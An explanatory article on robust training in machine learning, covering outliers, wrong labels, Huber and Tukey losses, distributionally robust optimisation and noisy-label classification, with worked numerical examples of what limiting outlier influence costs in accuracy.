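# Training machine-learning models to tolerate or learn from deviations, and what it costs in accuracy

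## What is a deviation, and how does ordinary training treat it?

A deviation is a training example that does not follow the pattern of the rest, or an input unlike any in the training set, whether an error, a rarity or a change in the world produced it. Large training sets commonly contain deviations, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", or a skin disease with a few dozen images among ten thousand. Models also receive unfamiliar inputs once they are in use. Robust training is a loose name for methods that fit models to data containing deviations. Ordinary training does not treat deviations specially. Their effect on the model follows from the arithmetic of an average, which can be done by hand.

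### Training by average loss

A model, for present purposes, is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. It turns an input x, say an image, into a prediction f(x; θ). A loss function ℓ compares the prediction with the recorded answer y and returns one number, small for a close match and large for a bad miss. Given n training examples, ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

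θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In statistics, "risk" means expected loss. It is "empirical" here because the average over the examples is used to estimate the expected loss over the unknown distribution they came from. Every example has the same weight, 1/n.

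Training gets to a low average by way of the gradient, the list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. At each step the procedure computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · (average gradient over the batch)

where α is the step size. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So each example adds its own pull on the parameters, and training settles where the pulls cancel.

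### Five numbers and two losses

Suppose five patients at a clinic waited 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 minutes, and the model is a single number m that represents all five waits. The 60 is an outlier, a training example far from what we would predict from the rest of the data.

The squared-error loss of a fit m on a value x is (m − x)², and its slope in m is 2(m − x). At m = 20 the five slopes are 22, 20, 20, 18 and −80. They sum to zero, so 20, the mean, is the best fit. The one patient with a long wait offsets the four who waited about ten minutes because the slope grows in proportion to the distance between m and x. If that patient had waited 600 minutes, the best fit would be 128, which is far from all five waits.

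Absolute error, |m − x|, has a slope of +1 wherever m lies above x and −1 wherever it lies below, however great the distance. At m = 10.5 the slopes are +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their sum is +1, so the loss falls as m moves down. At m = 9.5 the sum is −3 and the loss falls as m moves up. The minimum is at 10, the median. The outlier still pulls, but no harder than the 11 does, and replacing 60 by 600 leaves the fit where it was. (Huber's estimate, which uses squared error for small misses and absolute error for large ones, falls between the two.)

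Classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes, usually train on another loss, cross-entropy. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded class (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023, *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*). The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. Each tenfold drop in p adds another 2.3, without limit. Suppose 99 examples have p = 0.99 and one has p = 0.001. The 99 add about 1.0 to the total loss and the poorly fitted one adds 6.9, which is 87% of the sum. Its pull is less extreme than its loss, because an example's pull on the raw score from which the model computes the probability is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. But the well-fitted examples pull by only 0.01 each, so the poorly fitted one still pulls about as hard as the other 99 together.

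The single number m had to be a compromise between the 60 and the rest. A large neural network can often avoid this compromise because it has enough parameters to memorise the odd example. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, cite earlier work in which a standard image network fitted its training labels no matter what fraction of them had been randomly flipped, and then did poorly on new images. A network can also fit rare but genuine examples perfectly and still fail on new ones like them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ERM network reached 100% training accuracy on every combination of bird and background.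 On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% on its worst combination.

### Five kinds of deviation

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives three broad reasons why ERM falls short: the data may be too scarce to cover the input space, they may contain noise or annotation errors, and the model may be used under conditions that differ from those in which the data were collected. Five kinds of deviation fit into these three categories, and they call for different treatment.

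Wrong labels are the most familiar kind of deviation. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) lists several from a standard collection of film reviews, where "Lacks depth" is labelled positive and "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labelled negative. In other cases the label is right but the input is corrupted, as when a failing sensor speckles a photograph. A deviation can also be a rare but genuine case, with a correct label and an undamaged input. Ren and colleagues give the example of emergency vehicles, which a driving system must recognise although nearly all its training images show standard vehicles.

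A shift in conditions changes where the inputs come from but not what the labels mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions scans from another hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent. A new class is worse, because every label the model can choose is wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. It may well label the airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence if the picture contains some feature that separates the two.

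Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and those from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundaries between the five kinds of deviation are not sharp. Li and colleagues count noise corruptions as a form of shift, which makes sense if every image from a new camera is noisy but makes less sense if only one image in a thousand is. They also point out that an outlier need not be OOD, since it may come from a sparse region of the same distribution as the rest of the data.

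### Why an error and a rare case can look the same

The loss on an example depends on the model's prediction and the recorded label, not the true label. Suppose a driving dataset contains an ambulance correctly labeled "ambulance" and a delivery van given the same label by mistake, and the model assigns "ambulance" a probability of 0.02 for each. The loss is 3.9 for both, even though the model is wrong about the ambulance and right about the van.

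Forouzesh and Thiran report that mislabelled examples and hard but correct ones both have high loss and low confidence, and that networks learn both late in training. A filter that uses any of these signs will discard hard examples along with mislabelled ones, which may prevent the model from learning the true boundary between classes. Maini and colleagues likewise found that the usual measures of difficulty give similar scores to examples that are difficult for different reasons.

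*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, there is a point early in training when every correctly labelled example has a loss below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss of an even guess between two classes) and every mislabelled one has a loss above it. Without those assumptions the separation can fail badly, as a medical benchmark shows. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) altered 20% of the labels in a seven-class set of skin-lesion images, in a way that depended on each image. They then used Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled examples of the most common class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled example of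 two other classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correctly labelled examples in those two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the whole set.

Using more information than a single loss value helps. Maini and colleagues trained a network on half the data, then on the other half, and recorded when it began to misclassify examples from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of labels flipped, forgetting time separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first round alone. Forouzesh and Thiran use the distance between an example's internal representation and the centre of its recorded class, which in their tests grew with label noise but not with difficulty.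 *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how the model's confidence changes during training instead of how high it is. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from labels flipped at random, which is not how tired annotators make mistakes.

### Tolerating and learning

Tolerating a deviation means reducing its influence on the fitted model, while learning from it means increasing that influence. Suppose the 60 in the clinic example has weight w in the squared-error fit and the other four values have weight 1. The best m is then (40 + 60w)/(4 + w), which is 10 when w = 0, 20 when w = 1 and 35 when w = 4. The right weight depends on how the 60 arose, which can't be determined from the five values alone. If a clerk typed 60 instead of 10, the contamination of the data (the share that does not come from the distribution of interest) is 20%, and w should be near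 zero. If one patient in five really waits an hour, contamination is zero, and a manager who discards the 60 loses the most useful value.

The case for learning from deviations is strongest when a few unusual examples carry information that the common ones lack. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) describes training a face detector in which typical images eliminate most candidate rules, and rare ones then determine exactly what counts as a face. The hope is that this second step needs far fewer examples than the first.

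Ren and colleagues noticed that existing methods of reweighting examples by their loss rested on "two contradicting ideas". Methods for label noise favour examples with small losses, because these are more likely to be correctly labelled, while methods for rare classes favour examples with large losses, because these are more likely to belong to the minority. Neither rule works on a dataset with both problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that the problem is not properly defined until someone specifies an unbiased test set, and they use a small set of trusted examples for this. That seems right, and it means the choice of weights depends on the people who vouch for the trusted examples, not on the training data alone.

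A wholly new class fits neither aim. A model trained only on cats and dogs cannot output "airplane", however those examples are weighted, so the best it can do is decline to answer.

### How to state the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on correctly labelled, unaltered test data from the same source as the training data. The labels must be correct because even a perfect model scores only 90% on a test set with one wrong label in ten. Some datasets include both less reliable and more reliable labels. DRTiD, one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues use, has 3,100 retinal photographs with initial labels from community health workers for training and expert consensus labels that serve as the truth.

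Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. It depends on how the groups are defined, and it is imprecise for small groups. In a group of ten test images, one more mistake lowers the figure by ten percentage points. Accuracy under shift is accuracy on data from changed conditions, and it means little unless those changes are stated. Average accuracy depends on the mixture of groups, so that mixture should be stated too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, so a different mixture in the test set does not change the average.

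Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated tumour classifier reports 40%, in the example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), the tumour is malignant 40% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. As *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) sets it out, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

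ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A low calibration error can be misleading. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* points out that under existing measures, a miscalibrated predictor can score better than one that reports the true probabilities. A classifier that is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence on every input has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) therefore adds scores that also reward sharpness, meaning confidence that varies informatively across inputs.

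In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the most confident fraction of predictions on cervical smears, defers the rest, and measures the error as that fraction grows from one prediction to all of them.

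These measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical test of 100 images, 90 are of a common type and 10 are of a rare one. Model A classifies 88 common and 2 rare images correctly, while Model B classifies 80 and 8 correctly. Model A has 96% confidence on 50 images, of which it gets 48 right, and 84% on the other 50, of which it gets 42 right. Model B has 99% confidence on 50 images, of which it gets all 50 right, and 88% on the other 50, of which it gets 38 right. In the shifted test, rare images make up half the total, and each model's accuracy on each type is unchanged.

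| Measure (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy under shift | 58.9% | 84.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 6.5 points |
| Selective error at 50% coverage | 4% | 0% |

A developer who moves from A to B loses two points of clean accuracy and all of the calibration, but gains on everything else. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar trade on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. They compared ERM with training on the loss of the worst group, both under a strong penalty on large parameters. Training on the worst group's loss lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%.

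Model B's calibration is the easier loss to repair. Replacing its 99% confidence with 100% and its 88% with 76% removes the calibration error. This doesn't change the order of the predictions, so at 50% coverage the system answers the same 50 images as before, with the same selective error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) argues more generally that this kind of rescaling rarely changes the ranking of answers, which selective error depends on. The paper compares a classifier with a perfect ranking, which would place every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a model with 90% accuracy could answer up to 90% of inputs without errors. Model A makes two mistakes in fifty answers at 50% coverage, and no order-preserving adjustment of its confidence will remove them.

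## What does it cost to limit the pull of outliers?

In the clinic example, the 60-minute wait raised the mean to 20 minutes but left the median at 10. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied estimates like the median, and compromises between it and the mean, in a field called robust estimation. Their problems are often simple enough to solve exactly, so they can calculate how much accuracy is lost by limiting the pull of outliers.

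### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

The influence function measures what a few stray values do to an estimate. Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) the estimate computed from it. Mix in a tiny share ε of values at the point x, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by ε. In the notation of Loh (2021), in *A modern take on Huber regression*,

IF(x; T, F) = lim as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε

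where Δₓ puts all its weight on x. The influence of x on the mean is x minus the mean, which has no limit. On the median of normal data with standard deviation 1, it is 1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below. If 1% of the values are strays far above the centre, they move the median by about 0.0125, however far out they lie. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes this as the appeal of a bounded influence function: a little contamination can cause only a little bias.

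The breakdown point measures resistance to larger amounts of contamination. It is the smallest share of bad values that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) shows that this share is 1/n for the mean of n values, because a single bad value is enough. The median tolerates bad values in up to half the data. No estimate of a centre that shifts along with the data can do better, because beyond one half the bad values are the majority.

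Neither measure includes the statistical efficiency lost by limiting the pull of outliers. An estimate varies from one sample to the next, and its efficiency is the variance of the best available estimate divided by its own variance. With normal data, the mean is the best estimate of the centre, so an estimate with an efficiency of 50% needs twice as many observations as the mean for the same precision.

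### Huber's loss and Tukey's bisquare

Let e be the residual, the recorded value minus the fitted one. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a threshold k and linear beyond it:

ρ(e) = ½e² when |e| ≤ k, and k|e| − ½k² when |e| > k

Its derivative, which is the pull of the example on the fit, stops growing at the threshold:

ψ(e) = e when |e| ≤ k, and k · sign(e) when |e| > k

John Tukey's bisquare goes further. Its loss levels off, so a distant value has no pull at all:

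ρ(e) = (k²/6) · {1 − [1 − (e/k)²]³} when |e| ≤ k, and k²/6 when |e| > k

ψ(e) = e · [1 − (e/k)²]² when |e| ≤ k, and 0 when |e| > k

Take the five waits again (9, 10, 10, 11 and 60), a spread of 1 and the usual Huber threshold of 1.345. The best fit m is the point where the pulls sum to zero. If the four ordinary waits lie within the threshold and the 60 lies beyond it, then

(9 − m) + (10 − m) + (10 − m) + (11 − m) + 1.345 = 0

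so m = 41.345/4, or about 10.34. The assumption holds, because the 9 is 1.336 away from this value, just inside the threshold. Changing the 60 to 600 makes no difference. One can also read the result as a weighted mean in which the ordinary waits have weight 1 and the 60 has weight ψ(e)/e = 1.345/49.66, or 0.027.

The bisquare, with its usual threshold of 4.685, gives the 60 no weight and returns 10. But it needs a good starting point, such as the median. Fox and Weisberg describe the standard procedure, which starts with a rough fit, computes the weights, fits again and repeats. If it starts at the mean of 20, all five waits are more than 4.685 away, so every weight is zero and there is nothing to average.

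Both thresholds are multiples of the spread of the good data, which the calculation above took to be 1. In practice one has to estimate the spread, and the standard deviation is a poor choice because the outlier inflates it. The standard deviation of the five waits is 22.4, which raises Huber's threshold to 30 minutes and his estimate to 17.5. A common remedy is to estimate the spread as the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745. With residuals measured from the median wait, this gives a spread of 1.48 and a Huber estimate of 10.5.

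### The price in extra data

On large samples of normal data, the standard deviation of the median is 0.5/0.399, or about 1.25, times that of the mean. Its variance is therefore 1.57 times as large, and its efficiency is 64%. The thresholds that give 95% efficiency are 1.345 for Huber's estimate and 4.685 for the bisquare. Smaller thresholds give more protection against outliers but less efficiency.

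These figures are for clean data. The ranking changes if a tenth of the values come from a normal distribution with the same centre but three times the spread. The table gives the number of observations, calculated from the large-sample formulas, that each method needs to match the precision of the mean on 100 clean observations.

| Estimate | Clean normal data | One value in ten with triple spread |
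|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 180 |
| Huber, threshold 1.345 | 105 | 130 |
| Median | 157 | 180 |

Huber's estimate needs 5 extra observations per hundred to match the mean's accuracy when the data is clean, but saves 50 when a tenth of the data is three times as noisy. The median only matches the mean at that level of contamination, and needs worse contamination to beat it.

### Robustness as insurance

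Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, proposed a way to judge such trades. Earlier writers had treated rules for discarding outliers as significance tests and argued over how often a rule should discard something. Anscombe objected that a chemist who applies such a rule every day already believes that blunders occur and wants protection from them. He compared the rule to fire insurance, which a householder judges by the premium, the payout after a fire, and the likelihood of a fire. Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage increase in variance when all the data are good. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some are bad.

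For large samples with a known standard deviation σ, he calculated that a rule discarding any value more than 3.14σ from the mean has a premium of 2%. It discards about 17 good values in every 10,000. A blunder of 5.1σ does only one and a half times as much damage as discarding one good value at random, but a blunder of about 3σ still has an even chance of being kept. A 1% premium moves the limit to 3.37σ, which Wright had recommended for astronomical readings in 1884. By the same measure, the premium is about 5% for Huber's estimate and 57% for the median.

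Insurance gives much less protection for the same premium when the sample is small and σ is unknown. With three readings and a 2% premium, Anscombe's rule discards the highest or lowest reading only if it is at least 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other is. He called this rule "utterly useless and absurd".

Anscombe thought the householder need not worry much about the chance of fire if the premium is small and the protection good. That is reasonable when the premium is 2%, but it assumes that the outliers are blunders. Anscombe himself wrote that if an outlier reflects a real peculiarity of the population, it may still make sense to leave it out of a least-squares analysis, but a correct summary of the data would report it. Fox and Weisberg's regression of the prestige of 45 occupations on income and education shows the difficulty. Least squares gives income a coefficient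 of 0.60, and dropping two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, raises it to 0.87. Huber's method gives 0.70 and the bisquare 0.78, largely because they reduce the weight of those two. But ministers and conductors are real occupations, and they may be the ones that most interest a reader who wants to know what determines prestige.

### What more data cannot remove

A premium is a cost in variance, and more data will cover it. Contamination also causes an error that does not shrink as the data grow. In Huber's model a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest and a share ε comes from anywhere. Suppose the distribution of interest is normal with standard deviation 1, and its centre is either −δ or +δ. If δ is small enough, one can choose the contamination in each case so that the two mixtures are identical. No method can then tell the two centres apart, and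 whatever it answers, it misses one of them by at least δ. The largest δ for which this works satisfies

Φ(δ) = 1 / [2(1 − ε)]

where Φ(δ) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below δ. For contamination of 1%, 10% and 20%, δ is 0.013, 0.14 and 0.32.

The median achieves this limit. A share ε of values far above the centre moves it to the point m where (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½, which is the same equation. Huber's estimate at 1.345 is more efficient than the median but has slightly more bias in the worst case, moving by 0.18 at 10% contamination rather than 0.14. The mean of 51 clean observations has a standard error of 0.14, and even a million observations with 10% contamination cannot guarantee a smaller error than that.

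In many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a much larger error than necessary. If 10% of the data is contaminated and lies far out in every coordinate, each coordinate of the median is off by 0.14. Over d coordinates the distance from the true centre is then 0.14 · √d, which is 14 when d is 10,000. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that Tukey's multivariate median is optimal under contamination and the coordinate-wise median is not. Tukey's median is the point where the smallest share of data on either side of any plane through it is as large as possible. With enough normal data, its error stays roughly proportional to the share of contamination in any number of dimensions. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, construct estimators that reach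 the best possible rate of error and adapt to the share of contamination in several other problems, including regression with few relevant inputs.

Tukey's median is hard to compute because there are so many planes to check. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, explains that until a few years earlier nobody had an efficient algorithm for robustly estimating a mean in high dimensions, even under natural assumptions about the data. A short calculation suggests why one is possible. If a share ε of bad values shifts the mean by s in some direction, those values must lie about s/ε from the true mean on average, and they add about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. A large shift therefore raises the variance noticeably, so an algorithm can look for directions with too much variance and remove extreme values there.

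By the same argument, if we assume only that the good data has a variance of about 1 or less, a shift in the mean of up to √ε may go unnoticed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a guarantee of this order for training with both contaminated data and a change of conditions. At 1% contamination √ε is 0.1, about eight times the limit for normal data. The limit is larger because the good data may include rare but genuine cases. If 1% of the population really lies ten units out, those cases add about 1 to the variance and 0.1 to the mean, and a method that treats them as errors gets the mean wrong by 0.1.

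For estimates of the mean of normal data, contamination that someone chooses after inspecting the whole sample does little more harm than contamination that arrives at random. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), it raises the best achievable error by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Lopsided errors

The efficiency figures apply to symmetric errors, whose mean and median are equal, but waiting times usually have a long upper tail. Suppose the waits at another clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes and contain no mistakes. The median is 6.9 minutes. As more data are collected, Huber's estimate, with the threshold set from the median absolute residual, converges to about 8.3 minutes rather than 10. A manager who multiplies 8.3 by the number of patients will underestimate the total waiting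 time by 17%.

A robust fit here is better described as estimating a different quantity than as being wrong. Fox and Weisberg note that regression with absolute error estimates the median of y for a given x, not the mean. Anscombe made the same point about the output of farms and factories, where the mean yield is "inescapably what ought to be measured". The mean is also the right measure for insurance claims, electricity demand and anything else that someone has to add up.

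A related problem arises when the good data are symmetric but the bad values fall mostly on one side. Variance alone then no longer measures the damage. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) therefore choose the estimate that minimises a combination of variance and bias.

### Extreme inputs

Huber's loss limits the effect of a wrong y. It doesn't limit the effect of a wrong x. In linear regression the coefficients β solve

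Σᵢ ψ(yᵢ − xᵢβ) · xᵢ = 0

and although ψ has a ceiling, the xᵢ that multiplies it has none.

Suppose four points lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth has x = 100 and y = 0 because of a recording error. We fit a line through the origin, again with a spread of 1. At the correct slope of 1, the bad point has a residual of −100, which ψ cuts to −1.345, but multiplying by x gives a pull of −134.5. The four good points together can offset at most 1.345 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 13.45, of that. So the slope falls to 0.0013, where the line passes close to the bad point. Least squares gives 0.0030, which is slightly closer to the correct slope. In the Huber fit, the bad point now has a tiny residual and full weight, while three of the four good points are treated as outliers.

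The bisquare can recover the slope of 1, but only if the search starts near that value. If the search starts from the least-squares line, the slope stays near zero. Fox and Weisberg recommend starting from a method such as least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of only the smallest squared residuals (slightly more than half of them). They also warn against relying on such methods unless one trusts the model. If a line fits half the data perfectly, the other half may be bad, or the relationship may be a curve.

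Even outliers at moderate values of x can do harm if there are enough of them. Fox and Weisberg simulated 100 good points along a rising line and added a cluster of bad ones below it on the right. Regression with absolute error coped fairly well with 30 bad points, 23% of the total, but with 75 it did no better than least squares. They concede that with so many bad points, it is hard to justify calling one group good and the other bad. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) reports that when only the inputs contained outliers and the noise in y was moderate, most methods based on absolute error did worse than those based on squared error. The likely reason is that protecting against large errors in y usually reduces accuracy when there are none.

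### Neural networks

Everything so far assumes many observations for each parameter. Anscombe found that if an experiment estimates so many effects that only a fifth of its observations are left over to reveal errors, a 2% premium gives good protection only against blunders of 12.8σ, compared with 5.1σ in a large simple sample. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) studies regression in which the number of parameters grows with the data. With two observations per parameter, the variance of even the best-tuned Huber fit breaks down at 19% contamination. When a large network memorises its training answers, all residuals are zero, so the choice of loss makes no difference to the final fit.

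Much recent work uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst case over a set of distributions close to the observed one. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement of data points needed to turn one dataset into another. Unlike Huber's loss, which discounts part of the sample, DRO is meant to prepare a model for data worse than the sample, including outliers.

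Dakhmouche, Lunati and Gorji (2026), in *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning*, tested whether Wasserstein training nevertheless helps a network that learns from noisy numerical answers. Their network predicted the final state of a fluid from its initial state, with noise in 30% of the training data. Under Gaussian noise, Wasserstein training did about as well as ordinary squared error. Under Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, it did much worse. They attribute this to the formula used to compute the worst case, which is exact only if the loss meets certain conditions, such as a limit on how fast it can change with the input. With a flexible network, the loss may not meet them.

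Linear models do better. One of the Wasserstein methods in the 2017 comparison matched the best squared-error methods despite using absolute error. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that Wasserstein linear regression is insensitive to the noise level. In the square-root Lasso, a special case of the method, this means that one can choose the strength of the penalty without knowing how noisy the data are. Noise can still do harm, so the proof doesn't contradict the result for networks. Theory for networks is still at an early stage. *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows arbitrary label noise together with shifts between groups, but it studies only a single neuron.

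Other methods reduce the weight of suspect examples during training. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) does this in toy regressions with a tilted loss, under which an example's weight falls exponentially as its loss grows. Some networks learn a variance for each input and give less weight to the noisy ones.

Dakhmouche and colleagues propose a different method, Wasserstein batch matching. It pairs the predictions for a batch with the recorded answers in whatever way makes the total squared distance smallest, regardless of which input each belongs to. Suppose a model predicts 10.1 and 10.4 for two similar inputs, and noise has turned the answers into 10.6 and 9.9. The squared errors add up to 0.50 in the original pairing and 0.08 in the best one, so the noise has less effect. However, a model could also swap the answers to two inputs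 without penalty. To rule this out, the paper's proof that the method finds the right function covers only functions that rise and fall together with the true one.

In the tests on fluids, waves and electricity use, batch matching had lower error than squared error, with the largest gains under Cauchy noise. But the paper reports that it can do slightly worse than squared error when there is little noise, and that it handles discontinuities such as shock waves poorly. The main experiments don't include Huber's loss, so it remains unclear whether batch matching offers a better trade-off than that method, which dates from 1964.

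## Can a classifier learn from data with wrong labels?

In regression, a gross error often stands out because it is far from the other values. A wrong class label does not stand out in this way, because "dog" on a photograph of a cat is also a normal label for other photographs. A classifier can still learn when most of the labels are wrong, provided that the errors are scattered across the other classes, so that the correct label remains more common among similar examples than any single wrong one. How much accuracy the classifier loses depends on how scattered the errors are and on whether training stops before the network fits them.

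### Patterns first, errors later

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. One network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a network fitted 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. It still fitted about 90% with regularisation, the usual restraints against overfitting. One older network failed to fit random labels under a penalty on large parameters, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that in most of these tests the fit stayed extremely good despite regularisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that natural images and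 gradient training do not prevent memorisation either.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks had learned something from the correct labels while memorising the rest.

Neural networks learn patterns and memorise noise at different times. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks from different random starting points for a single pass through the data. With real data, many examples were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or incorrectly by nearly all of them. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. This is probably because real examples share simple patterns, which a network learns within the first pass, whereas it has to memorise random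 examples more or less individually. Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, hindered memorisation of noise without harming what the network learned from real data.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, observed the same order in CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. The average probability that the network gave to the wrong labels stayed low at first, then climbed quickly. The simplest remedy is to stop training before the climb. One needs held-out examples to see when accuracy peaks, but their labels need not be clean if the errors are uniform. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. A classifier with true accuracy a then agrees with the held-out labels at the rate

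(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 48.9% against those labels, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 54.4%. Both scores are far too low, but the more accurate model still scores higher, which is enough to choose when to stop training.

A classifier that memorises wrong labels can be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs, even when its accuracy on ordinary test data remains high. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove this vulnerability for data that lie in dense clusters, each belonging to one class. Once the training set is large enough to contain a wrong label in every cluster, each input in a cluster is close to a mislabelled example. An adversary can then make any classifier that fits all the training labels misclassify any input in the clusters by changing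 that input slightly.

### A loss under which uniform errors cancel

Another approach is to choose a loss for which the errors average out. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, showed when this works. Write L(i) for the loss on a prediction if the recorded label is i, and let y be the true class. Under uniform noise, the label stays y with probability 1 − e and turns into each of the other classes with probability e/(K − 1). The expected loss is

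(1 − e) · L(y) + [e/(K − 1)] · Σ L(i), summed over all i other than y

Now suppose that the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction. Ghosh and colleagues call such a loss symmetric. The sum over the wrong labels is then C − L(y), so the expected loss becomes

[1 − eK/(K − 1)] · L(y) + eC/(K − 1)

Averaging over all inputs gives the same relation between the risk R on clean data and the risk on noisy data:

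R(noisy) = [1 − eK/(K − 1)] · R + constant

Noise shrinks the differences between classifiers, but the best one still ranks first as long as the multiplier is positive, which requires the noise rate e to be below 1 − 1/K for K classes. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At 90% noise with ten classes, the labels are purely random, so no method could learn from them.

Absolute error is symmetric because its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. If the network gives probability p to the recorded class, that probability is 1 − p below its target of 1, and the other classes' probabilities are a total of 1 − p above their targets of 0. The loss is therefore 2 − 2p, and the losses for all K labels sum to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum varies with the prediction. With three classes, the sum is 3.3 for a prediction of one third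 each and 9.2 for a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Under cross-entropy, uniform noise therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions, much as label smoothing is designed to do.

In tests by Ghosh and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 60% uniform label noise lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% when training with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, the same level of noise lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and from 78.1% to 53.3% with absolute error. Absolute error did much better, but its 25-point drop is hard to reconcile with a proof that noise makes no difference.

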